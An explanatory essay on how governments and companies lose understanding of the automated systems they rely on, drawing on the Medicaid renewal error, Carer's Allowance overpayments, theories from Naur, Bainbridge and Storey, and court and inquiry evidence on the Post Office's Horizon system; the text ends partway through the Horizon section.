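# How institutions lose understanding of the automated systems they depend on

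## What it means for an institution to understand an automated system

Governments and companies use software to make decisions that staff once made by hand, such as whether a family qualifies for health insurance or how much tax a firm owes. An automated decision is a decision about a person or an account that software makes with little or no human judgement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, a guide for Australian federal agencies, covers both programs that calculate a payment from a formula in legislation and tools that make predictions. Institutional understanding is the combined knowledge, in an organisation's people and records, of what such a system does, why it does it and how to change it safely.

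Many of these systems are old. A legacy system is an old system that is still essential but hard to change because the people, tools or records behind it are scarce. US law defines the term more loosely, as "outdated or obsolete", and agencies apply their own definitions. The Department of Defense counts a system as legacy when it plans to retire it within three years, and some agencies have no standard definition, according to *Information Technology* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The eleven federal systems that GAO identified as most in need of replacement were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight of them used outdated programming languages. The best known of those languages is COBOL, a business language from 1959 that many benefit, tax and banking systems still use.

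AI agents, the newest of these systems, are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and other software, with limited human direction. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did not try to resolve the differences. It required systems to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, act directly on their surroundings (in practice, by having write access to a computer) and adapt to new tasks. An agent selects its own steps, unlike a benefits program from the 1970s, which follows conditions that somebody wrote down. An organisation that depends on either one still needs people who can tell what the system did and whether that was right.

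### Where the understanding sits

No single person understands a large system, and this was true long before AI. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed staff on 17 large projects. One of the three problems they analysed was the "thin spread of application domain knowledge", meaning that few of the people building the software knew much about the work it was for. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, treats partial knowledge as normal in software teams. On her account, the team together must understand enough to change the system safely and coordinate its work. She calls a shortfall in that shared understanding cognitive debt. Intent debt arises when nobody wrote down what the system was for, or the record is out of date. So if no one at an agency can explain the whole of its payment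 system, that is not evidence on its own that anything has gone wrong.

Staff in different jobs know different things about a system. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, separates implementation knowledge (how a system works) from application knowledge (how and where people will use it). A developer may know that a payment program rounds in the company's favour in rare cases, while a manager may know that the people receiving the payments are poor. Each needs the other's knowledge to see the harm. Some experienced engineers have both kinds of knowledge, but the institution loses that combination when they leave. Much of what they know was never written down. *Managing Design Knowledge to Provide Assistance to Large-Scale Software Development* (1992) called such knowledge "folklore", available only by asking an expert.

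Suppliers also hold a share of this understanding, sometimes a large one. In US benefit programmes, Congress legislates, federal agencies issue regulations and states add their own conditions. *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code* (Kennan and Soka, 2022) found that much of the interpretation and accuracy testing then falls to whoever builds the software. A contractor's programmer may decide what counts as a household. To address this, Australia's Ombudsman has told agencies to get assurance from contractors that a system meets legal requirements, and to name a position, such as a department secretary, with ultimate responsibility for decisions made without human judgement, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*. Naming a position establishes who answers for a decision but does not give that person any knowledge of how the software reached it.

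A system's code is the most complete record of what it does, but usually a poor record of why. Even working out what it does takes effort, because some of its rules are implicit. *AgentModernize* (2026), a proposal for using AI to convert old software, distinguishes explicit rules, which appear in the program's conditions and comments, from implicit ones, which a reader has to infer from default values, error handling or the way modules depend on each other. For example, a program that treats a blank income field as zero is applying a rule about who gets paid that no legislature passed.

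### Four abilities

People say that an organisation "understands" its system when they may mean any of four abilities:

1. Operating it: entering data, running the overnight jobs, restarting it after a failure, sending out the letters.
2. Explaining one of its decisions: reconstructing which data and which rule produced this result for this person, and which law or policy justifies it.
3. Changing it safely: predicting, before an alteration, what else in the system the alteration will affect.
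4. Recognising when it is wrong: comparing its output with a right answer that comes from somewhere other than the system.

Operating a system takes less knowledge than explaining, changing or checking it, because staff can follow a written procedure and leave the rest to the software. It is also the only one of the four that staff do every day. An institution can therefore keep operating a system for years after losing the ability to do the other three.

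Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, offers a large-scale example from 2023. Federal rules require states to renew a person's coverage automatically when data they already hold show that the person still qualifies. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, or CMS (2023), the federal agency in charge, said it believed that a number of states had programmed their systems to run this test on whole families instead of individuals. Children usually qualify at higher incomes than their parents, so a family-level test can deny automatic renewal to a child who still qualifies. In Wyoming, the limit was 200% of the federal poverty level for a child and 48% for a parent, as Axios reported in *Biden admin warns states about kids losing Medicaid coverage* (2023), so in a family at 100% the child qualified but the parents did not. Within weeks, 29 states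 and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the fault, and about 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*.

All of those states could operate their renewal systems, but Axios reported that many had not been aware of the problem. Georgia told CMS that its process was wrong but was still working out how far the error reached. Florida and Texas attested that theirs was correct, though such an attestation is only as reliable as the state's ability to check its own code. By then, Texas had ended coverage for between 500,000 and 750,000 children, and hundreds of thousands more had lost it for procedural reasons in Florida and Georgia combined, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families in *CMS takes swift action to require states to address Medicaid auto renewal* (2023).

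An institution's ability to change a system safely can depend on one person. The US Environmental Protection Agency's system for monitoring gamma radiation around the country is one of the eleven that GAO included. According to the agency's 2021 analysis, staff had written some of the software in-house, and the main developer supporting it was already eligible to retire. Storey lists signs that a team no longer understands its system: developers become reluctant to change it, a change produces results that its author did not expect, and newcomers struggle because the documentation explains what the code does but not why.

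### One rule in four places

A business rule is a condition written into software that carries out a law or policy, such as when a payment stops. (The Business Rules Group's 1995 definition, which BRCommunity quotes in *What the Business Rules Group (BRG) Has to Say About Business Rules*, is broader and covers any statement that defines or constrains some aspect of a business.) *Business Rules in e-Government Applications* (2018) points out that in public administration such rules tend to be spread across the source code of many separate modules, which makes them hard to change and keep consistent. Traceability is the ability to follow each business rule in the code back to the law or policy that justifies it. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) identifies a lack of traceability as one reason policy updates take so long.

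An invented benefit makes the problem concrete. It pays £80 a week, and a person loses it for any week in which they earn more than £200. The rule exists in four places:

- The statute contains the rule itself.
- The policy manual adds what the statute leaves out, such as how to turn monthly pay into a weekly figure.
- An experienced caseworker remembers the limit, and also remembers that a single high week is usually overtime. If the claimant phones to explain, she lets it pass.
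- The code has two copies. One program compares each week's earnings with 200 and withholds the payment. Another looks back every few months for weeks above 200 and bills the claimant for anything already paid.

The four versions already differ slightly, since nothing in the statute supports the caseworker's leniency. For people on steady wages they all give the same result, so nobody has a reason to compare them.

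Now the legislature raises the limit to £220 and applies it to average earnings over four weeks. A claimant with irregular shifts earns £250, £190, £210 and £190. Her average is £210, so the law entitles her to payment for all four weeks, a total of £320.

| Where the rule is kept | Its content after the amendment | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | £220, applied to the four-week average | £320 |
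| Policy manual | £220; averaging only for people with a regular pattern of work, which the policy team took to be the intention | £240 |
| Caseworker's memory | £220 for each week; one high week passes if the claimant phones | £320 if she phones, £240 if not |
| Code | Payment program: £220 for each week. Debt program: still £200 for each week | £240, then a bill for £80 |

The office still operates the system and sends the letters on time. But if the claimant asks why she owes £80 for a week in which she earned £210, staff will look up the limit, find £220 and be unable to explain the debt. The programmer who changed the limit in the payment program believed that she had changed it everywhere. The caseworker reaches the lawful amount for a reason unrelated to the new law, and only for people who ring up. The manager who checks payments against the manual is in the worst position, because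 both give £240 and the check passes even though both are wrong. A traceable system would have given the programmer a list of every place in the code that depended on the amended section, including the debt program.

Britain's Carer's Allowance comes close to this. It pays £83.30 a week (2025–26) to people who provide at least 35 hours of unpaid care, and a carer who earns even a penny over £196 a week loses all of it. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, traced how the earnings rule was interpreted and applied. Regulations from 1996 allow officials to average fluctuating earnings over a full cycle of work if there is one, and otherwise over five weeks or another period that gives a more accurate figure. The Department for Work and Pensions publishes a manual based on that law, but its staff also had unpublished guidance, issued in 2020, with conditions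 so tight that several told Sayce "I've never had a case" where averaging applied. The team handling alerts from tax data did not routinely average at all. The computer system behind the benefit dates from 1997, and the department can no longer change it significantly. Many carers believed their earnings were averaged over the tax year.

The law had not changed, but the guidance had departed from it. According to a minister's statement published by the UK Parliament, *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), faulty guidance was in place from April 2015 to September 2025, an earlier start than Sayce gave. The department expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. Sayce found no evidence that the earnings data were wrong; the error was in the version of the rule applied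 to them. Sayce therefore rejected comparisons with the Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

### Lost, never held, held but not used

An institution can fail to understand its system in three ways, and they need different remedies.

An institution can lose only understanding it once had. It can recover that understanding by interviewing former staff, searching old files or reading the code, and then practice enough to retain it.

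Sometimes nobody in the institution ever had the knowledge, perhaps because a supplier made the relevant choice or because no one asked. Bringing people out of retirement will not help in that case. The institution has to obtain the knowledge for the first time, through testing, an audit or a contract that obliges the supplier to hand it over.

Understanding of a system is held but not used when some staff or suppliers have it but it does not govern decisions. Better documentation does little to help, since the information already exists. The remedy is to change who has to listen to whom. Gogoll describes how this problem can arise without bad faith. Engineers may not see why a technical detail matters to others, and when they do, colleagues may discount the warning as beyond the engineers' role. This is a conceptual argument about ethical knowledge in software firms, so it shows that the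 pattern is plausible, not how common it is.

One case can contain more than one of these failures. The Department for Work and Pensions did not use knowledge it held. Its published manual stated the law on averaging correctly, but the 2020 guidance appears to have gone out without input from its policy or legal teams. The department had also never considered what share of working carers were running up earnings-related overpayments, which Sayce calculated as one in five between 2019 and 2024. She could not establish why the 2020 guidance was introduced. The reason may have been lost or never recorded.

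Saying that an institution "lost" its understanding of a system requires evidence that somebody there once had it, such as a dated memo, a design document or a witness. People use the word when an old system baffles its owners, but present ignorance is just as consistent with nobody ever having understood the system. The Medicaid error remains unclassified because the states' admissions don't show whether the people who first programmed the renewals knew the individual-level rule. The same distinction has to be made in every case that follows, from Horizon and Australia's Robodebt welfare-debt scheme to companies now putting AI agents to work.

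### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each can show something different:

- Theories of organisational learning and forgetting give reasons to expect understanding to fail in certain places, but cannot establish that it did.
- Court judgments and public inquiries can establish who knew what, and when, because judges and commissioners can compel documents and testimony. They follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures occur.
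- Technical audits can show that code departs from the law, rule by rule, often without showing whether anyone knew.
- Statistical studies can show whether institutions with older systems get worse results, though not what went on inside any one of them.
- Experiments can show cause and effect, mostly in individuals over hours rather than in institutions over years.
- Surveys and field reports can show how widespread a practice is, to the extent that the people answering know what their own organisation does.

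## Theories of how understanding is lost

Computer scientists, psychologists, economists and sociologists have tried to explain how an organisation comes to depend on a system it does not understand. Most of their theories are older than today's AI, and several are about factories or aircraft. The theories differ on whether the organisation ever understood the system, and therefore on what an investigator should expect to find.

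### Knowledge that stays with the builders

Naur (1985), a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers mainly produce knowledge, and that documentation is secondary. He called this knowledge a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a benefits program knows which part of the real world each piece of code deals with, why the code is the way it is, and how best to alter it when the world changes.

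Naur held that some of the understanding needed to modify a program well cannot be written down. Somebody has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he argued that people recognise such resemblances as they recognise a face or the taste of a wine, without criteria they could list.

His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had built one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have ruined the design's simplicity. Group A's members spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.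 Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but many different kinds of additions had made it useless.

The other example is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factory production. The manufacturer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on it full-time since the design stage, and they relied almost entirely on the annotated code and their own knowledge. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly had problems that the manufacturer's programmers easily solved.

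On this view, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. The death becomes visible only when someone asks for a modification and the remaining staff cannot respond intelligently. An observer of a dead program would see normal daily output, perhaps full documentation, and a growing number of changes that each work but fit the design badly. New programmers can inherit the theory only by working closely with people who already have it.

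Naur called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", but a few lines later he made the weaker and more testable claim that revival is costly and liable to produce a theory that does not match the code. He preferred to discard the program and let a new team solve the problem afresh. His evidence is thin for such strong advice. It consists of two cases that he had experienced himself or heard about from people directly involved, with no comparison cases.

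### Systems that nobody ever understood

Naur's theory assumes that somebody once understood the program. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, doubted that this was true of many large systems. He expanded the argument in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which has a chapter on incomprehensible programs.

The 1972 article contrasts programs based on explicit theories with programs that lack them. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, was based on explicit theories, so a user who thought one of its answers was wrong was disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics, unless the program had a bug. Many programs that governments and armed forces relied on had no such theory. They were "enormous patchworks" of techniques that teams had put together, often over many years, and most of the original programmers had left or moved to other work by the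 time the system came into use.

Weizenbaum concluded that these systems make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and that no one can change the rules much because any substantial modification is likely to stop the whole system from working. People can add to such a system, but too many of them depend on it to abandon it. He also expected responsibility to disappear, since officials would defer to "what the machine says" and there would be no author to argue with. If he was right, even the earliest files should contain no coherent rationale. The article is a warning rather than a finding, because he mentioned target selection in Vietnam and Pentagon war games but gave no details of how anyone built the systems involved.

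Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and what they need to do. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but opaque to the analysts who have to modify it. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on the 1976 book, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue: a person may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

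Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged badly"), a historian's rereading of the book, was unconvinced that any of this threatens human reason, because people use many tools without understanding how they work and do not surrender their judgement to them. That is a fair point about most tools, but a public body that stops someone's benefit owes that person a reason, and the reason is inside the program.

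### Skills that fade when the machine does the work

The theories so far are about programmers, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who operate an automated system and have to take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, took her examples from industrial plants and aircraft flight decks.

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in requires knowledge that the automation gives the operator no chance to use. This kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching does not stick without practice. Manual skill also fades, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring a plant may handle it like a beginner. Operators usually take over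 because something unusual has happened, and the job then demands more skill than average.

The first operators of an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which no one could expect later generations to have. Her theory implies that an organisation may see little wrong until those first operators retire.

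Monitoring fails for other reasons. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making them write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, operators have no sound basis for that judgement. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control.

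She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to work by methods and at a speed that they could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

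In a benefits office, the closest equivalent to a plant operator is a caseworker who used to calculate payments and now approves the computer's figure. The argument about practice applies well to that job, but the argument about speed applies less well because a caseworker may have days to look into a doubtful case. Bainbridge also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure.

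### How fast an organisation forgets

Economists have tried to measure how quickly the effects of practice wear off in a whole organisation, which they call organisational forgetting. A standard model is:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E is the organisation's stock of experience, q is new practice (for a factory, the number of units it builds in a month) and δ is the share of old experience that survives from one month to the next, so knowledge depreciates at a monthly rate of 1 − δ.

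With a δ of 0.95, for example, the stock shrinks by 5% a month if practice stops, leaving 54% after a year (0.95 to the power of 12) and 29% after two. If practice continues at a steady rate q, the stock settles at q/(1 − δ), or 20 months' worth of practice. A team that makes four changes to its system every month therefore levels off at 80. If it then drops to one change a month, its stock falls slowly toward 20, with about 52 left after one year and 38 after two. During those years, the team would look more capable than its current workload can sustain.

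Each of an office's abilities has its own q, so operating a system every day does little to preserve the office's ability to change it.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied this model to Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Manufacturers normally need less labour per aircraft as they build more. Lockheed's labour requirement per aircraft fell at first but rose after the company cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that experience depreciated by about 4% a month, so about 61% of the experience held at the start of a year remained at the end.

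The economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski later argued that this kind of estimate is too high. They re-examined the L-1011 alongside the MD-80, an airliner made by McDonnell Douglas, where two of them had worked. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports that costs at both companies rose only slightly around strikes and quickly returned to normal. Managers and supervisors had filled in on the production line, so the firm still had the knowledge even if individual workers were out of practice. When the economists added strikes and parts shortages to their model, forgetting played a much smaller role.

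Estimates of knowledge loss at American shipyards in the Second World War have shrunk in the same way. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that yards building Liberty cargo ships lost knowledge at 15% to 25% a month. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used National Archives records and found much smaller rates that "may well be zero". A blog post, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary that puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no depreciation in seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm.

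| Setting | Estimate from | Loss per month | Left after a year without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| L-1011 airliner | Benkard | about 4% | about 61% |
| Liberty ships, archive records | Thompson, as summarised in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Architectural engineering | *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* | close to zero | nearly all |

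The architectural firm is probably the most similar to a software team, since both sell design work, and it was the only one with almost no loss. However, all of these studies inferred knowledge from productivity, and none tested whether people could explain what they had made. The figure of 5% a month is not a sound estimate for a benefits agency. In the model, knowledge declines with less practice, but the evidence on how fast is weak.

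Staff turnover is a separate cause. If 10% of a system's remaining builders leave each year, 12% of the original group is left after 20 years (0.9 to the power of 20), or three people from a team of 25. The knowledge may not leave with the people who go. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that hiring and firing did not contribute significantly to changes in the shipyards' productivity. Naur's theory suggests that a team could replace every member over 20 years and lose little understanding, as long as each newcomer worked beside someone who already understood the program.

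### Knowledge in the wrong place

An organisation can also have the knowledge it needs, but with the wrong people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes one way this happens, drawing on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and use their discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter each case into a computer that guides the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides almost every case, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer questions from the public.

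In the last stage, discretion passes to the people who turn the law into code. Statutes still contain vague words, and these people's choice of what the words mean applies to every case. Bovens and Zouridis worried that few of the usual legal and democratic checks applied to this step. Their theory predicts that caseworkers will be unable to explain or correct a result, and that specifications and code will contain interpretations of the law that no legislator has approved.

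The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way understanding is lost in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage them, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that there was a margin of safety and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with damaged seals, they used what they had already accepted as the baseline. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal something that their own standards once ruled out. She found that the engineers and managers had mostly been following their organisation's rules.

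Nobody in that case forgot anything. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. An institution that has normalised a fault should therefore have many reports of the same anomaly on file, each with a reason for carrying on, and the reasons should get easier to accept over time.

### Three debts

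The most recent of these theories, written with generative AI in mind, began in a course Storey taught in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week eight, one team was stuck because simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain how the parts were supposed to fit together or why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written the reasons down.

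Programmers already used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that shortcuts in a program create later by making it harder to change. Storey adds the cognitive and intent debt described earlier, and each of the three can make the others worse. When nobody has recorded a system's purpose, newcomers misunderstand the system and make poor changes to its code, which then becomes harder to understand. A team that does not know what its system is for also cannot write the missing records.

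AI speeds this up. Programmers have to form some idea of how code works to write it themselves, even badly, but they can skip that step when they accept code from an AI system. If that code is well designed, technical debt may fall while the other two debts grow. Storey also cites Shaw and Nave, who found that "cognitive surrender", the habit of accepting AI output with minimal scrutiny, raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong. A team with this habit would overestimate how well it understands its own software.

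Besides reluctance to make changes, surprising results and slow progress by newcomers, Storey lists these warning signs:

- Team members lose track of who knows what, and each asks an AI system instead of a colleague.
- Only one or two people really understand the system, and the others worry about what will happen if they leave.
- The system's behaviour drifts away from what its owners believe it does, and they find out during testing or from an incident with a customer.
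- AI agents need long explanations before they can make a change, or produce solutions that are technically correct but miss the point.
- People gradually forget requirements that were never part of a visible feature, such as limits on the use of private data.

Like Naur's, this theory starts from cases its author happened to see. The signs are plausible, but most have other possible causes. For example, a newcomer may be slow because the work is hard. The signs are most useful as a list of things to look for, and practitioners' reports from inside companies better indicate how common they are.

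### Working without full understanding

Software engineers have a good reply to most of this, which is that organisations have run enormous systems for decades without anyone understanding the whole. They divide a program into modules that each do one job and exchange data in a fixed way, so a programmer has to understand only the module she is changing. Automated tests then show whether the change has broken anything, and documents supply whatever else she needs to know. Some of the practitioners that Storey mentions go further and argue that a system's history does not matter, because people can reconstruct whatever they need to know. Others think that detailed understanding is often unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust their staff without it.

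Naur answered the point about modules by citing Oskarsson's study of changes to a large commercial system with 500 programmers. Oskarsson looked closely at which modules each change affected but not at how long the programmers had worked on the system. The study still mentioned decisions that programmers had implemented "in the wrong block" and referred to the system's "philosophy". Naur took this as an indirect admission that modules depend on people who know what belongs where. He had a similar answer to those who wanted flexibility built in from the start. Each piece of flexibility takes work in advance and is useful only if the future turns out the way the designers expected. Rosenberg made the related point that structured programming, a method of writing code in an orderly form, tidies the program without necessarily making sense of the process used to design it.

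Storey concedes more, since her model never required anyone to understand the whole system. She also values documents more highly than Naur did, because a team that has lost its understanding cannot recover it without some record of what the system was for. But tests can pass while the product does the wrong thing, and a team that has an AI system write its documentation may seem to understand the system when no one has done the thinking. She leaves open how much cognitive debt an organisation can safely carry.

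The engineers' reply works for changes that stay within a module designed to contain them, but it works badly for changes that cut across modules, as amendments to the law often do. In the invented earnings rule described earlier, tests on the payment program could have confirmed the new £220 limit while the debt program continued to use £200. A test can also be wrong because the person who wrote it misunderstood the rule. If the policy team has misread the statute, a test based on its manual will accept the wrong amount.

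### Where the theories disagree

The early records of a system are the best place to test Naur's theory against Weizenbaum's. If Naur is right, an investigator who goes back far enough will find people who could explain the design, whereas Weizenbaum's theory predicts a patchwork that nobody could explain even then.

The theories also differ on timing. In Naur's account, understanding is lost when the team breaks up. The forgetting model predicts a gradual decline wherever practice stops, even if everyone stays in their job. Bainbridge expects the trouble to come later, when the last people who did the work by hand retire. In Storey's account, understanding can be lost within weeks, while the whole original team is still there.

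Naur and Storey disagree about documents. Naur's theory predicts that a team that has never met a system's original builders will get some of the system's rules wrong when it works them out from the code and files, and that the errors will appear when the team tries to change something. A team that recovered the rules accurately this way would count heavily against his theory.

Bainbridge and Vaughan both gave reasons to distrust a long period without a disaster, which most accounts treat as reassuring. The two mechanisms they described would leave different evidence. Under Bainbridge's, staff are out of practice because they have had almost no faults to deal with, whereas Vaughan's requires a long list of faults that staff have learned to live with.

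Finally, when some people had the knowledge but it did not affect decisions, Bovens and Zouridis would expect those people to be designers and suppliers, and caseworkers and senior officials to be unaware. Vaughan would expect the decision-makers to have seen the warnings and had reasons for discounting them. Internal emails and technical logs from the time can show which happened.

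## Court and inquiry evidence on the Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is the computer system that British post offices use to record sales, banking and stock, and to calculate how much cash each branch should have. Postmasters, most of them self-employed, run the branches. When the cash fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office held the postmaster liable and in many cases prosecuted them. But software faults could make money appear to be missing, and more than 900 people faced wrongful prosecution, according to BBC News' *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*.

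*Bates v Post Office*, a lawsuit by about 555 claimants led by the former postmaster Alan Bates, forced the disclosure of many internal records. The High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, accepted the claimants' main arguments in two judgments in 2019. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, later took evidence from the Post Office and from Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon. The emails, fault logs and testimony show in unusual detail who knew that Horizon could be wrong, but show less fully why that knowledge had so little effect.

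### What Horizon did

Horizon began as a way to pay welfare benefits. Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, described the original joint project between the Post Office, the government's benefits department and ICL, a computer company that became part of Fujitsu. In May 1996, ICL's project unit won a contract for a payment card to replace the paper books that branches stamped and exchanged for cash. The partners abandoned the card in 1999, which the unit blamed on "greater than expected complexity". That July, the Post Office agreed to use the work to automate its branches. Until then, branches had kept their accounts on paper, some with help from separate software.

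Horizon's rollout began in about September 1999 and finished around the start of 2002, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025). Fujitsu replaced the original version, Legacy Horizon, with Horizon Online in 2010, and replaced that in 2017 with the version that branches still use.

Most of Horizon's calculations were simple additions, but it handled about six million transactions a day, for thousands of branches and many products. In 2004, Fujitsu described it as Europe's largest non-military IT contract. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness in the High Court, estimated that the system had more than 100,000 documents, so a lack of documentation does not explain what followed.

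### How a branch could lose money it never had

Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction twice with opposite signs. When a postmaster sells a book of stamps for £8.40, the branch has £8.40 more in cash and £8.40 less in stock, so the total stays the same. If someone records only half of a transaction, the total changes and a clerk can find the mistake from the records alone. Worden explained that the method became common because the alternative, counting the actual money and stock, was slow and expensive.

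Double entry does not catch every error. If the software records a whole transaction twice, it repeats both halves, so the books still balance. Only a cash count will reveal the problem, and it will show that the branch has less money than it should, but not why.

One of the faults the High Court examined is named after Dalmellington, a village in Ayrshire. In October 2015, a postmistress there was moving cash from her main branch to an outreach service, a part-time counter elsewhere.

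1. The main branch recorded £8,000 going out, in a pouch with a barcode.
2. At the outreach counter, the postmistress scanned the barcode, and Horizon recorded £8,000 coming in.
3. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open, so she pressed Enter again.
4. Each press recorded another delivery. After four, Horizon showed £32,000 arriving in a pouch that contained £8,000.

Suppose that the outreach counter already had £2,000 in its till (an invented figure):

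| | Cash in the till | Cash according to Horizon | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the delivery | £2,000 | £2,000 | none |
| Enter pressed once | £10,000 | £10,000 | none |
| Twice | £10,000 | £18,000 | £8,000 |
| Three times | £10,000 | £26,000 | £16,000 |
| Four times | £10,000 | £34,000 | £24,000 |

Someone who compared the two branches' records could spot this error, because £8,000 had left one and £32,000 had reached the other. When Fujitsu searched for other cases, it found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches, going back to 2010. Postmasters or Post Office staff had already corrected 108 of them. So the Post Office had a check that usually worked for this fault, but it needed a second record to compare with Horizon's, and a branch has no such record for much of its ordinary counter business.

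The Post Office expected postmasters to pay for shortfalls they could not explain. Horizon then had no way to record a dispute (it now has a "Dispute" button), so a postmaster who disputed the figure could only phone a helpline.

Experts for both sides in the High Court agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. The Post Office argued that such errors were very rare compared with the millions of transactions Horizon processed correctly. They were, but their rarity is weak evidence that a particular shortfall was real. Suppose that in one month, across 11,500 branches, faults create 10 false shortfalls while theft and human error create 90 real ones. The chance that a fault creates a shortfall at any given branch is less than one in a thousand. But investigators look only at the 100 branches with shortfalls, and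 in one in ten of those, no money is missing. The judge, Fraser, rejected the Post Office's statistical argument.

### What Fujitsu's staff knew

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Legacy Horizon could show losses or gains that were "illusory rather than real". In 1998 an internal task force reviewed the part of the software that handled counter sales and branch accounts. In its report, the task force harshly criticised the code's quality and raised the possibility of rewriting it. Managers decided to keep the code and go on fixing its faults.

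The Post Office knew about one serious problem too. While testing Horizon in 1999 to decide whether to accept it, its staff logged acceptance incident AI376, about the integrity of accounting data. Branches' cash accounts did not always match the transactions that reached the Post Office's central systems, because some transactions had gone missing on the way. The Post Office accepted Horizon that September on condition that the supplier reduced the errors and built a new check to detect them, and it resumed the rollout in January 2000. At least some people at the Post Office knew from the start that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong, because they had negotiated over how often this could happen.

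After the rollout, most of the knowledge about Horizon accumulated at Fujitsu. Its support engineers kept a Known Error Log, a database that described the symptoms of each fault and how to deal with it, so that others could recognise the problem on later calls. This is close to what the theorists of forgetting would recommend, since it kept what engineers had learned available to others after they left. But the log belonged to Fujitsu, and the Post Office did not routinely consult it. When the claimants asked for it during the litigation, the Post Office's lawyers at first dismissed it as a red herring, but it became one of the experts' most important sources.

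The Callendar Square fault, named after a branch in Falkirk, shows how long knowledge of a problem could stay among the engineers. Legacy Horizon used Riposte, messaging software made by Escher, to copy transactions between the terminals in a branch. Sometimes a terminal stopped receiving the copies. A postmaster who transferred cash between tills might then not see the transfer and might enter it again, with the same result as at Dalmellington. In February 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote in an email that the problem had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks. A fix arrived that spring, about six years after the fault first appeared.

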